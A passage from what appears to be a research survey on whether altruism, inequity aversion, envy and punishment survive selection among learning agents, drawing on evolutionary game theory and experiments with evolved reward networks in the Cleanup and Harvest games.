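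How large a weight this supports follows from comparing two quantities. By its choice of action, an agent with weight w has pushed its effort past the selfish optimum, to the point where one more unit would cost it w · k · a′ in extrinsic reward. Against a partner that sees and responds, that extra unit also raises the partner's effort by k(1 + w)/2, which is worth k · a times as much to the agent. When the two players are alike, a equals a′, and the cost and the benefit balance if

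w = k(1 + w)/2, which gives w = k/(2 − k)

The stable altruism weight thus equals the amount by which a partner's effort rises for each unit increase in one's own. Possajennikov (2000) showed that this is the only evolutionarily stable weight when every agent has some weight and plays the resulting equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues later re-examined this result by adding agents committed to a fixed action.

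### Moderate and maximal weights

With k = 0.5, the stable weight is 1/3. The table below gives a single newcomer's extrinsic reward in three populations. "Seen" means that residents know the newcomer's weight and respond to it, and "unseen" means that they mistake the newcomer for another resident.

| Residents | Residents earn | Newcomer | Earns if seen | Earns if unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
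| w = 0 | 0.444 | w = 1/3 | 0.446 | 0.441 |
| w = 1/3 | 0.469 | w = 0 | 0.465 | 0.473 |
| w = 1 | 0.500 | w = 0 | 0.510 | 0.563 |

In a population of moderate altruists, a selfish newcomer puts in less effort than the residents. If the residents can see that it is selfish, they reduce their effort from 0.75 to about 0.73, and the newcomer earns less than the residents earn from one another. If they cannot see it, they keep their effort at 0.75 and the newcomer earns more than they do.

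A visible selfish newcomer still exploits the altruistic resident it meets, earning 0.465 to the resident's 0.446. The residents resist invasion because they nearly always meet each other, and they earn more than 0.465 when they do. A visible altruist that enters a selfish population also earns less than every partner it meets, but it spreads because 0.446 is more than the 0.444 that selfish agents earn with each other.

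A population with w = 1 earns the most but is the least protected against invasion. Its members respond to a selfish newcomer by lowering their effort only from 1 to about 0.86, which leaves the newcomer with 0.510. A visible newcomer with a weight of 1/3 earns more, at 0.520. Moderate altruists as well as selfish agents can therefore invade a fully altruistic population, and a population that loses full altruism need not fall all the way to w = 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that the stable weight approaches 1 only as k does.

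At k = 0.5, residents have little protection against a visible selfish newcomer, whose payoff is less than 1% below theirs. Noise in measuring or copying agents could easily hide this difference. The residents' advantage would also disappear if finding out what their partners were like lowered their payoff by more than about 0.004 per encounter.

Stronger complementarity greatly increases both a selfish newcomer's disadvantage when residents can recognise it and its advantage when they can't. With k = 0.9, the stable weight is about 0.82 and residents earn 1.99 each, while members of a selfish population earn 0.83. A selfish newcomer earns 1.32 if residents can see that it is selfish and 3.02 if they can't.

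### When visibility favours spite

If k is negative, the stable weight is also negative. For example, k = −1 and m = 1 describe two firms selling into the same market, where each unit sold lowers the price for both. Two selfish firms each sell 1/3 and earn 0.111. A firm with w = −1/3 sells more because it values the harm to its rival, and a selfish rival that knows this sells less to keep the price from falling further. The spiteful firm earns 0.12, so spite spreads. Once every firm is spiteful, they all sell too much and earn only 0.094.

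Bester and Güth trace the difference to whether the players' choices are strategic complements or strategic substitutes. Actions are complements if one player doing more makes it more worthwhile for the other to do more, and substitutes if it makes it less worthwhile. In their game, k determines both whether a player's effort helps its partner and how the partner responds. In other games the two can vary independently, so a player's effort might help its partner and also give the partner a reason to do less.

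*Cleanup* may work like this once the river is clean enough for apples to grow well, because one agent's cleaning then leaves its groupmates with less to gain from cleaning. An agent known to care about the group would give the others a reason to stay in the orchard, and it might do better if they knew that it would not clean up after them. The analysis above supports this, because the stable weight follows the partner's response, which is negative here. Nobody has tested the prediction in *Cleanup*, and the game is far more complicated than a single choice of effort.

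### Altruists in the prisoner's dilemma

Altruists cannot get a selfish partner to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but they may still benefit from each other if they can see one another's weights. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) let an altruistic trait δ evolve between 0 and 1. An agent maximises (1 − δ) times its own payoff plus δ times its partner's, and all agents know each other's δ. Dividing by 1 − δ gives an altruism weight of w = δ/(1 − δ) on the partner's payoff, so δ = 0.5 corresponds to w = 1.

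R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from defecting against a cooperator, and S from cooperating with a defector. Salahshour and Couzin find two thresholds for δ. An agent prefers to cooperate with a partner that cooperates when δ is above (T − R)/(T − S), and with one that defects when δ is above (P − S)/(T − S).

In terms of w, the thresholds become (T − R)/(R − S) and (P − S)/(T − P). Each is the payoff an agent loses by cooperating divided by the payoff its partner gains. The first applies when the partner cooperates, and the second when the partner defects.

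The two thresholds define four types of agent:

| Type | Weight | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defector | Below both thresholds | Always defects |
| Conditional cooperator | Above the first, below the second | Prefers to match its partner |
| Conditional defector | Above the second, below the first | Prefers to do the opposite of its partner |
| Unconditional cooperator | Above both | Always cooperates |

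A given prisoner's dilemma can have either conditional cooperators or conditional defectors, but not both, depending on which threshold is lower. Conditional cooperators exist only if T − R is smaller than P − S, meaning that cooperating sacrifices less payoff with a cooperator than with a defector. This condition is the discrete version of a positive k.

Salahshour and Couzin mostly use T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, and vary R. With R = 4.5, the thresholds in w are 0.11 and 0.25. Two conditional cooperators have more than one equilibrium available, and in the main version of the model they randomise. With a weight of about 0.18 each, they cooperate half the time. The row player's average payoffs are then:

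| | Meets unconditional defector | Meets conditional cooperator | Meets unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defector | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Conditional cooperator | 1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Conditional cooperators can invade a selfish population. When they see that a selfish partner will defect, they defect too, so they earn 1, like everyone else. On the rare occasions when two of them meet, they average 2.6. An unconditional cooperator could not invade this way because it earns 0 against every selfish resident.

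Once conditional cooperators are common, unconditional cooperators outperform them because they avoid the losses from occasional defection. But as unconditional cooperators spread, selfish agents can exploit them and return. Conditional cooperators then regain the advantage, since they defect against selfish agents and keep cooperating with the rest, and the cycle repeats.

In the simulations, 10,000 agents started out selfish, and one in 1,000 offspring received a random δ. Altruistic weights spread and cooperation reached high levels when R was above 4, where R + P exceeds T + S. When R was below 4, defectors dominated. The results changed little when agents were placed on a grid and played only with their neighbours. With smaller populations or lower mutation rates, one type could by chance take over the whole population for a time, so that periods of high and low altruism alternated.

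Altruistic weights survive here in the sense that selection keeps bringing them back. But the population still periodically fills up with defectors, so this result offers little reassurance to an operator who wants every agent to remain prosocial.

### Why the choice of game matters so much

The donation game lies on the boundary. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, whether or not the partner cooperates, so both thresholds equal c/b and no altruism weight produces a conditional cooperator. The prisoner's dilemma that Tennant and colleagues used has the same property, with both thresholds at one half. With a smaller weight, their utilitarian agent would have cooperated either always or never.

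Hill and colleagues give an example in which altruists lower a population's total payoff. The thresholds in that example are 0.05 and 9.5, so agents with a wide range of weights are conditional cooperators, including the altruists, whose weight is 1. The altruists lower the total so much because they cooperate without knowing whom they will meet. If they could see their partners' weights, they would defect against selfish agents and avoid the loss.

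Salahshour and Couzin also ran their model on two milder dilemmas. In a stag hunt, unconditional cooperators took over completely, which fits Peysakhovich and Lerer's finding that prosocial learners help where cooperation is already an equilibrium. In the snowdrift game, each player prefers to cooperate if the other defects, because mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. The population settled at the smallest altruism weight that produces unconditional cooperation. Agents with lower weights lost payoff in confrontations, and agents with higher weights risked being consistently exploited.

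The snowdrift result is less secure than the others because it relies on agents randomising when they have several equilibria. When Salahshour and Couzin had them settle on a definite pair of actions instead, the population consisted of conditional defectors, with one member of each pair cooperating and the other taking advantage.

### What can other agents see?

All of these results assume that agents know each other's weights before they act. Salahshour and Couzin defend this assumption for small groups and for societies with reputations or other recognisable cues, but they concede that uncertainty about motives could change the outcome.

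An artificial agent's altruistic weight is hard for co-players to see. A developer can publish a reward formula, but a co-player would need some way to check that the agent was trained on it. Even if it was, the agent may have learned something different from what the formula rewarded. The agents of Hughes and colleagues could observe one another's accumulated rewards, and those of Tennant and colleagues could observe one another's past moves, but neither set of agents received its partners' reward formulas.

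Co-players can infer a weight from behaviour. In the effort game, anyone who knows k and m and sees both players' efforts can solve for w if both players are at equilibrium. With k = 0.5 and m = 1, an agent that chooses 0.75 against a partner's 0.75 must have a weight of 1/3. In the donation game, co-players can infer very little this way, because every weight above 1/3 leads to the same action.

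Learning can make it unnecessary to know the weight. Suppose a resident with w = 1/3 is paired permanently with an unrecognised selfish agent. The resident begins at 0.75 and its partner at 0.6875. If they take turns adjusting to each other's last choice, the resident is within 0.001 of the "seen" equilibrium after two adjustments, without any information about its partner's reward. This depends on agents staying together long enough to adapt to each other individually. If they change partners constantly and cannot recognise anyone, they can adapt only to the average partner, and the hidden-motive result applies.

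DiGiovanni and colleagues make a related argument for assuming visibility. They cite economic results showing that, under certain conditions, players who meet repeatedly and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule come to predict each other accurately. They also acknowledge that players often have an incentive to send false signals about their preferences. In the effort game, the gain from a successful disguise is the difference between the "unseen" and "seen" columns. For a selfish newcomer among stable residents, this gain is only 0.008 when k is 0.5, but 1.70 when k is 0.9. The games in which visible altruism does the most good are also the ones in which faking it brings the largest gain. Newcomers that specialise in imitation are a separate threat.

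### Partial visibility

The stable weight is smaller when co-players can see it only some of the time. Suppose that in the effort game with k = 0.5, residents recognise a newcomer's weight in half of all encounters and otherwise assume it matches their own, and the newcomer knows which has happened. Repeating the earlier calculation gives a stable weight of about 0.15, compared with 1/3 under full visibility. If residents recognise the newcomer's weight in only one encounter in ten, the stable weight is about 0.03. Residents with a weight of 1/3 could still keep out a fully selfish newcomer if they recognised it slightly more than half the time. But they could not keep out a newcomer slightly less altruistic than themselves, so the weight would gradually fall.

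Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) developed the general theory of partial visibility, allowing agents to have any preferences. Gamba reports that they found the result for hidden motives still holds when motives are slightly visible. In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 4.5, residents who cooperate and recognise selfish newcomers once in a hundred encounters will lose to them, because a newcomer gets 5 instead of 4.5 in the other ninety-nine.

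They also found that selfish behaviour can be unstable even when players rarely see each other's preferences. In a population of defectors, newcomers might defect by default and cooperate only when they are certain they have met one another. If that happens in 1% of their encounters with each other, they lose nothing to the residents and gain a little among themselves. At low visibility, then, neither cooperation nor defection is necessarily stable in a prisoner's dilemma.

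The certainty is essential. Pardo (2017) showed in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that if signals about a partner's preferences are almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium (one in which any player that switches alone does worse) remains evolutionarily stable, however often the signals arrive. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is such an equilibrium. A rare newcomer that cooperates based on an almost uninformative signal will cooperate with selfish residents almost as often as with its own kind, and nearly everyone it meets is a resident.

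Among artificial agents, reliable inspection of a co-player's training could let altruists enter a selfish population, even if such inspection is seldom possible. Frequent but ambiguous evidence from past behaviour might not, unless agents can combine enough of it to tell whether their current partner is altruistic.

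## Does inequity aversion survive better than altruism?

In most economic models, inequity aversion survives better than altruism, mainly because an inequity-averse agent stops cooperating when it expects its partner to defect. But the preference can persist without the cooperation it was meant to produce. When guilt and envy evolve separately, usually only envy survives, but guilt is what makes an agent cooperate in the donation game.

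### When agents recognise each other

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an agent with a guilt weight β above 1/4 prefers to do whatever its partner does, whereas an altruist cooperates regardless. If agents can see each other's types, inequity-averse agents can therefore invade a selfish population in the same way as Salahshour and Couzin's conditional cooperators. They lose nothing to selfish partners and can earn 2 each by cooperating with one another, though they could also get stuck in mutual defection.

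Once they are common, they don't need to recognise every selfish newcomer. If they recognise a newcomer in a share v of encounters and cooperate in the rest, it earns 3(1 − v) on average, while they earn 2 from one another, so the newcomer fails if v is above 1/3.

Altruists can still let selfish agents invade, as they did in Salahshour and Couzin's model. Altruists earn 2, the same as the inequity-averse residents, so their share can grow by chance. A visible selfish newcomer gets 3 from each altruist and 0 from each inequity-averse agent, so it can invade once altruists make up more than two-thirds of the population.

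### When types are hidden

If an agent can't see its partner's type, it has to act on the probability p that the partner will cooperate. Cooperating gives it an average utility of

2p − (1 − p)(1 + 4α)

and defecting gives it p(3 − 4β). Cooperating is at least as good if

p ≥ (1 + 4α) / (4α + 4β)

With envy (α) and guilt (β) both at 0.5, the partner must cooperate with a probability of at least 0.75 for cooperation to be worthwhile. Envy makes cooperation harder because it lowers the reward for cooperating with a defector. Raising α to 1 raises the threshold to 0.83. If α is at least as large as β, as Fehr and Schmidt argued, and β is below 1, the threshold is always above 0.625.

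In a large population with random matching, the highest p that agents can reasonably expect is the share of inequity-averse agents, since selfish agents always defect. With α = β = 0.5 and the most cooperative behaviour possible, average extrinsic rewards are:

| Inequity-averse share | Inequity-averse agents earn | Selfish agents earn |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.70 | 2.70 |
| 76% | 1.28 | 2.28 |
| 74% | 0 | 0 |

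Above the threshold, hidden selfish agents earn one point more than inequity-averse ones, the same advantage they have over altruists, and so they spread. Below it, everyone defects and earns the same, so selection stops acting on the preference and the shares of the two types change only by chance. Under the replicator equation, inequity-averse agents fall from 99% to 75% of the population in about 3.5 units of time and then stay there, whereas altruists keep declining towards zero.

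Inequity-averse agents could therefore make up nearly three-quarters of a population without any cooperation taking place. If their share drifted back above 75% and they started to cooperate again, selfish agents would regain their advantage.

Longer relationships let agents learn about their partners, but also give selfish agents a reason to pretend to be fair-minded. Duffy and Muñoz-García, in *Cooperation and signaling with uncertain social preferences*, study a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, in which one player doesn't know whether the other is inequity-averse. In equilibrium, a selfish player cooperates at first to pass as fair-minded, then defects in the last round while its partner still cooperates. Over ten rounds of the donation game, this pattern would give the selfish player 21 and its partner 17, while two fair-minded players would get 20 each. The selfish player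 still does best, but it now earns only one point more than a fair-minded player would in the same position.

### Two games with opposite effects

An inherited preference may help an agent in one kind of encounter and harm it in another. *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games* (Güth and Napel, 2005) models a large population that plays two games. In the ultimatum game, one agent offers another a share of a sum of money, and if the second agent rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the second agent cannot reject the offer. Agents meet at random, are equally likely to play either role, and know each other's preferences.

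Envy helps the agent that receives an offer in the ultimatum game, because a selfish proposer that knows its partner would reject a low offer makes a higher one. Guilt makes an agent give away money it could have kept, and in the dictator game the agent gets nothing in return. If the weights on envy and guilt can evolve separately, the envy weight therefore grows while the guilt weight falls until guilt no longer affects behaviour. Agents end up splitting the money equally in the ultimatum game and keeping all of it in the dictator game.

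In the donation game, the agents this process produces would always defect. An agent with β = 0 has no reason to give up the extra point from defecting against a cooperator, however large its envy weight.

Guilt does better if a single number sets an agent's aversion to inequality in both roles and both games. The outcome then depends on whether a distributor's discomfort rises more slowly or more quickly as the gap gets wider:

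| Distributor's discomfort | Share of ultimatum games | Ultimatum split | Dictator split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises more and more slowly | Any | 75–25 | 100–0 |
| Rises more and more quickly | Up to about 80% | 59–41 | 100–0 |
| Rises more and more quickly | 90% | 51–49 | 62–38 |

The last row comes from applying Güth and Napel's formula to a population that plays the ultimatum game 90% of the time. Dictators in that population give away 38% of the money even though nobody can punish them for keeping it. They are generous because the same trait gets them better offers in the far more common ultimatum game.

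A designer could create this link between guilt and envy by copying agents with a fixed ratio of the two, but agents from elsewhere might not have that ratio. An agent with the same envy and no guilt would get equally good offers and keep everything in the dictator role, so it would spread.

Güth and Napel also added a third player who receives part of the money but cannot accept or reject the split. Guilt, meaning a dislike of being ahead of the third player, can briefly benefit the responder because the responder then needs more money before it will accept an offer. The advantage disappears once guilt is strong enough that the responder wants a share to go to the third player instead. In the long run, the proposer and the responder each take half, and the third player gets nothing.

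In *Reciprocity* (Berninghaus, Korth and Napel, 2006), agents in the same two games could care about reciprocity as well as equality. They evolved a strong preference for reciprocity but little interest in equality itself. *Will Equity Evolve?* finds that in fair-division problems, a preference for equity is evolutionarily stable only if the parties have similar power. A selfish agent may therefore learn to treat an envious partner fairly but still take everything from a partner that can't retaliate.

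For all of their results, Güth and Napel assume that agents know each other's preferences at least some of the time. They acknowledge that their conclusions would change if preferences were entirely private.

### Coexistence with selfish agents

Müller combined a social dilemma with a coordination problem and a distribution problem, and found that selfish and inequity-averse players can coexist. The threshold in the donation game suggests one way this could happen. Suppose agents with hidden types also play a second game in which inequity-averse agents earn 0.3 more than selfish ones. When fewer than 75% of agents are inequity-averse, nobody cooperates in the donation game, so the advantage in the second game makes the inequity-averse share grow. Above 75%, inequity-averse agents start cooperating and lose a point per encounter to selfish agents, which outweighs the 0.3, so their share falls.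 Their share therefore hovers around 75%, and cooperation repeatedly starts and stops.

### Rejecting unfair offers in small groups

The vengeful responders studied by Huck and Oechssler can spread without being recognised, but only in a small group.

Suppose everyone makes unfair offers, and each agent plays every other agent once in each role. A vengeful agent gives up the small offer, ε, each time it rejects one. But it never has to make an offer to itself, so it faces one fewer vengeful responder than a selfish agent does. Averaged over all games, its advantage in a group of N agents is

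(2 − ε) / (2(N − 1)) − ε/2

With ε = 0.1, a vengeful agent earns 0.056 more per game than a selfish one in a group of ten but 0.026 less in a group of forty.

Huck and Oechssler then divided a larger population into groups that split whenever they reached a maximum size. If that size is below 2/ε, proposers almost always make fair offers in the long run, however large the whole population is. In larger groups, either fair offers or entirely selfish groups can last. Fair offers require, roughly, a vengeful majority, but they don't require anyone to be generous. Agents split the money equally because they fear rejection, and the vengeful type doesn't mind having more than its partner.

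### Learning to ask for half

The strongest recent result in favour of inequity aversion comes from Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, which models learning agents. The same two players divide ten units in each of 50 rounds. Each demands 2.5, 5 or 7.5 without knowing the other's demand, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than ten. Each player counts the other's past demands and chooses the demand that would bring the most utility if the other kept making demands in the same proportions.

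The inequity-averse agents lose 0.25 utility for every unit of difference, whichever player is ahead. Over 50 rounds, each type earns on average:

| | Selfish partner | Inequity-averse partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent | 228 | 223 |
| Inequity-averse agent | 236 | 234 |

The inequity-averse agent earns more whichever partner it has. Inequity-averse agents took over in 990 of 1,000 simulated populations of 200 agents, and even in 77 of the 87 populations that began with 20 or fewer of them.

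Part of the advantage comes from faster agreement. Two inequity-averse agents settle on compatible demands after about three rounds, while two selfish agents take about six and waste more units. Inequity-averse agents are also harder to push into accepting the small share, because they accept it only when nearly certain that their partner will demand the large one. When an inequity-averse agent met a selfish one, about 7% of pairs settled on an unequal split that favoured the inequity-averse agent, and 2% on one that favoured the selfish agent.

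These agents had no information about each other's types, yet inequity aversion spread. This doesn't contradict the theorems on hidden motives, because asking for half is already a selfish agent's best response to a partner that asks for half. Inequity aversion helps agents settle on an even split sooner. It can't help them settle on cooperation in a single donation game, where a selfish agent's best response is always to defect.

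Torsell's figures also show that agents with stronger inequity aversion can invade populations with weaker aversion, up to a weight of 1, the highest tested. At that weight, an agent asks for half unless it is certain what its partner will do. An agent that always asked for half would do practically as well, so the result supports a firm commitment to equal shares more than concern for the other player.

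Torsell cautions that the model includes only two types and one game, and that inequity aversion may be a disadvantage in other settings. How the agents bargain also matters. Torsell reports that Kim and Lee (2023) studied a version in which players make alternating offers without knowing how much there is to divide. Inequity aversion evolved when players knew each other's types, but the result did not hold when they were uncertain about them.

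### Who pays for the punishment?

Envy can produce cooperation by making agents punish those who get ahead, as it did in *Harvest*. But an agent that cooperates and never punishes, known as a second-order free-rider, gets the same benefit while giving up less reward.

For example, suppose that after a donation game, each player can give up 0.5 of its payoff to reduce its partner's by 2. An envious agent with α above 1/3 will do this to a partner that defected against it, because this narrows the gap between them by 1.5. Suppose also that agents do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time. With α = 0.5 and no guilt, everyone does best by cooperating as long as more than about 57% of the population is envious.

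A selfish agent then cooperates to avoid punishment but never punishes anyone itself. It earns about 0.024 more per encounter than an envious agent, because envious agents sometimes punish accidental defections, which lowers their own payoff. This disadvantage is only about a fortieth of the one altruists face, so the envious share declines slowly, but cooperation collapses once that share falls below 57%.

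One reply is that punishing barely reduces what punishers earn once nearly everyone cooperates. Herold (2010), in *Carrot or Stick*, accepts this but finds that it isn't enough to sustain punishers in a large population without groups. If nobody defects by mistake, punishers and non-punishers earn the same, so nothing restores the punishers' share when it drifts down. If there are any mistakes, punishers earn less. This is a serious problem for reinforcement learners, which have to try actions at random to find out what they earn. Herold allows that cooperation may still last in one case, when random changes keep pushing the two types towards equal numbers and a small share of punishers is enough to deter defection. *Harvest* might meet the second condition, since one envious agent in five was enough to improve the result.

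Reputation can give punishers a private reward. Torsell describes a model by Nowak and colleagues (2000) in which proposers in the ultimatum game know responders' past behavior, and responders known for rejecting low offers receive higher ones. But a reputation for fining others in *Harvest* would mostly protect apples that anyone can pick. The punisher would get a private reward only if others avoided harming it in particular, for example by leaving it the apples nearest to it.

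Punishers could also fine agents that fail to punish. An envy term might encourage this without any extra rule, because an agent that has paid to fine a defector is behind a cooperator that hasn't. In the example above, though, the gap would be only 0.5. Paying another 0.5 to close it is worthwhile only if α is above 1, so an agent with α = 0.5 would punish defectors but not those who fail to punish them. A larger α would lead to more punishment, but each fine would lower the punisher's extrinsic reward, so an agent that fined only defectors would still earn more.

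Agents could instead contribute to a common fund for fining both defectors and anyone who hasn't contributed. If the fines are high enough, selfish agents will contribute to avoid them, so punishers no longer bear the cost alone and the envy term becomes unnecessary. But someone has to collect the money and enforce the rules even when nobody is defecting.

Herold's own solution puts agents into small, randomly formed groups that last long enough for them to learn how many punishers their group contains. Suppose a group has five agents in a position to punish, and the others cooperate with them only if at least three of the five are punishers. When exactly two of the first four are punishers, the fifth agent's type determines whether all five get cooperation. If cooperation adds 3 to each of the five agents' payoffs and punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5, punishers spread when they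 make up more than about 19% of the population and decline when they make up less. Once they had spread, they would still make up about 96% of the population if 5% of encounters involved accidental defections.

This fits Herold's general result that, in such groups, punishers either take over or disappear. Rare punishers can pass the threshold if agents can also reward cooperation. Agents that give up some of their own payoff to reward cooperators can invade a selfish population, because they lose little while few others cooperate. Their presence can then allow punishers to spread, and the punishers eventually displace both the selfish agents and the rewarders.

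## What happened when reward terms were left to evolve?

Wang and colleagues evolved the reward terms of agents playing *Cleanup* and *Harvest*, and prosocial terms emerged in two of their set-ups. In one, they grouped cooperators with other cooperators. In the other, all five players in a group had the same reward term. When each agent had its own term and met the others at random, cooperation failed in *Cleanup* and improved only moderately in *Harvest*. The experiment shows that selection can produce a good prosocial term, but it is weak evidence that the term would survive among selfish learners, because neither successful set-up let selfish learners mix freely with cooperators.

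### Why a useful reward can differ from fitness

Automated searches for reward functions began with single agents. Singh, Lewis and Barto (*Where Do Rewards Come From?*, 2009) define the best reward function as the one that gives an agent the highest average fitness over a range of environments. They count fitness over the agent's whole life, including the period when it is still making mistakes, so the best reward to learn from need not be fitness itself.

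In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best function based on hunger alone also penalised thirst. The best gave a hungry agent a reward of −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Functions that rewarded the agent too much for not being thirsty lowered its fitness.

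A prosocial term could help an agent learn in a similar way. An agent that cleans the river in *Cleanup* has to wait before it can eat, and the apples its groupmates eat in the meantime are an early sign that cleaning works. Wang and colleagues argue that an evolved reward term can turn the long-run effects of an action into a reward that arrives soon after it. Unlike a thirst penalty, though, a prosocial term also benefits the agent's groupmates, which compete with it to be copied. Singh and colleagues tested each reward function on an agent living alone, so this conflict could not arise.

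### How the reward terms evolved

Wang and colleagues kept a population of 50 agents and drew five for each episode of 1,000 steps, with 500 episodes running in parallel. Each agent learned from its extrinsic reward plus the output of a very small neural network, the "reward network". This network took five numbers as input, one for each player, with the agent's own always first.

In the backward-looking version, these numbers were running totals of recent extrinsic reward that decayed by 2.5% per step. Hughes and colleagues had used similar decaying totals. In the forward-looking version, each number was a player's own current estimate of its future extrinsic reward.

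If f is the list of five numbers, the network added

u = v₁ · max(0, W₁ · f + b₁) + v₂ · max(0, W₂ · f + b₂)

to the agent's reward. W₁ and W₂ each contain five weights, one per player, so the whole formula has 14 adjustable numbers. Each half of the formula takes a weighted sum of the players' totals, adds a constant, replaces a negative result with zero and multiplies what is left by v.

This is enough to express rough versions of the hand-designed reward terms. Positive weights on the groupmates' totals and a positive v make the agent altruistic. A positive weight on the agent's own total, negative weights on the others' and a negative v produce something like guilt, because the agent loses reward once it gets ahead. If both v₁ and v₂ are zero, the agent is a selfish learner, so selection could have switched the social term off completely.

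After a period of learning without selection, the higher-scoring agents were copied. Fitness moved only 0.1% of the way towards the latest result after each episode, so one lucky game made almost no difference. Mutations raised or lowered a number in the reward network by 0.1. A copy also inherited everything its parent had learned, its parent's learning rate, and a setting that controlled how randomly it acted.

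Wang and colleagues varied how agents got their reward networks. In the individual version, each agent had its own network, and selection copied it according to that agent's extrinsic reward. In the shared version, the reward networks formed a separate population. All five players in an episode used the same network, and selection copied it according to the group's total extrinsic reward. Selection still copied the players' learned policies according to each player's own extrinsic reward.

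The researchers also varied how they grouped agents. In one method, they picked five agents at random. In the other, they ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. In *Cleanup*, the ranking used the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In *Harvest*, it used how far the agent's earnings had fallen below its group's average.

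### Which set-ups produced cooperation

With backward-looking rewards, the total extrinsic reward per group was:

| Reward network | Matching | *Cleanup* | *Harvest* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | By cooperativeness | About 0 | About 400 |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | By cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
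| Shared by all five | Random | Very high | Very high |

In *Harvest*, a group gets a total of 400 when everybody picks apples as fast as possible. The shared networks did about as well as the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues designed and tuned by hand.

With individual networks and random matching, selection tended to produce selfish reward terms, as it does in the donation game. The moderate improvement in *Harvest* may have come from fines instead. Agents with individual networks fined one another more often than agents with a backward-looking shared network, and Hughes and colleagues had found that one agent willing to fine others could make a whole group pick more slowly. A selfish agent may also fine others, because each fine sets back a rival.

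Grouping cooperators together had no effect without a reward network. An agent that happened to clean a lot would join other cleaners, but each of them could still earn more by going to the orchard and would learn to do so. The reward network gave agents a lasting reason to clean, and grouping let those agents earn enough to be copied. In the individual version, neither would have been enough alone.

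### What the evolved rewards encouraged

Wang and colleagues examined the shared, backward-looking networks after 150 million training steps and found that the two games had favoured different social preferences. In *Cleanup*, one of the two v values had evolved to nearly zero, so the result depended almost entirely on the other half of the formula. They interpret this as a simple preference in which an agent finds it rewarding when others get rewards.

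The weights inside the formula were positive but otherwise arbitrary. With only positive weights, one half of the formula alone cannot compare an agent with its groupmates, so it cannot penalise the agent for being ahead. The evolved term in *Cleanup* was therefore closer to altruism than to the guilt that Hughes and colleagues used in the same game. Both terms solved the dilemma when every agent had them, but they would probably fare differently against a selfish player. A guilty agent can learn to stop cleaning once it falls behind, whereas an altruist would still be rewarded for cleaning.

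Selection did not act against this weakness because every player in an episode had the same reward network. A network that stopped its carriers from cleaning for a selfish groupmate would have gained no advantage.

In *Harvest*, v₁ and v₂ were both large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents needed a more complex reward to stop others from taking too many apples. For example, the formula could reward an agent as the group's recent harvest grows, then penalise it once the harvest passes a certain level. Groups with the backward-looking shared network used few fines and divided the apples very evenly. Agents in these groups seem to have held back mainly because of their own reward terms. A selfish newcomer would therefore have faced little punishment, at least until the others learned to fine it.

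In *Cleanup*, equality was lower and less stable even when the group earned a lot. Agents may have been dividing the work, with some cleaning while others ate.

Forward-looking networks gave lower and less stable results than backward-looking ones, though a shared forward-looking network still beat having no network. This is probably because an agent estimates its future reward poorly until it has learned the game, so a reward network that relies on those estimates is unreliable early in training, when the agent most needs guidance. Backward-looking networks instead use a running total of apples, which is accurate from the first episode. Forward-looking networks did very well when Wang and colleagues let each agent's learning adjust the other agents' estimates too, but this amounts to training the group centrally, which agents with separate owners are unlikely to allow.

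### Could a selfish agent have got in?

When two players share a reward term, an altruist never meets a selfish agent, which is the encounter that normally drives altruists out. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, two players who share an altruistic term earn 4 in total and two who share a selfish term earn 0, so selection favours altruism.

In the shared version, unlike the individual one, players shared a network and selection scored it on the group's total. Either change alone would favour altruism in the donation game. If two players share a term but selection scores it on one player's earnings, an altruistic term scores 2 and a selfish one 0. If each player has its own term but selection scores it on the pair's total, an altruist adds b − c = 2 to that total whatever its partner does, while a selfish player adds nothing. Wang and colleagues made both changes at once, so their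 results do not show whether both were needed in *Cleanup* and *Harvest*.

Neither protection would apply to an agent from outside. Its owner would choose its reward and would probably decide whether to copy it based on what that agent earned rather than what the group earned.

The shared version included some individual competition, because selection copied the policies of players that earned more than others. A player that ate while the rest cleaned could therefore spread its behaviour. But it then had to keep learning from whichever reward network its next group shared, and with a prosocial network it would learn to clean again. The learning rate also evolved according to individual earnings, so some free-riders might have kept their habits for longer by learning very slowly. The high group totals suggest that such agents did not become common enough to do serious damage.

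The individual version with matching by cooperativeness comes closer to a test of invasion. Selfish reward terms could arise there by mutation and compete on individual earnings, and cooperation still reached a high level. But the matching soon grouped any agent that stopped cleaning with others that did not clean. Mutations also changed the reward network only slightly, and each copy started with its parent's trained behaviour, so a fully selfish learner was unlikely to appear suddenly in a group of committed cleaners, the way it could if somebody added one from outside.

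Wang and colleagues also compare a shared reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that follow it do well. They acknowledge that their model isn't a standard case of multilevel selection, since players constantly switch between reward networks. The comparison leaves out that one person can often break a norm while the rest of the group continues to follow it.

### Honest signals and visible rewards

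The matching depended on a measure of cooperativeness that agents could not easily fake, because an agent had to spend time cleaning to rank highly in *Cleanup*. But the measure covered only the last episode, so an agent could clean in one episode to join a good group and then eat in the next. Learning within an episode would not teach this strategy, because the benefit comes in the next episode, but a designer could program it.

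The measure for *Harvest* was less direct. An agent might earn less than its groupmates because it left apples to grow back, because it was clumsy, or because others had fined it for greed, and the ranking would count it as cooperative in all three cases. Wang and colleagues say that honest signals are not normally available in these games, and they developed the shared version partly to avoid needing them.

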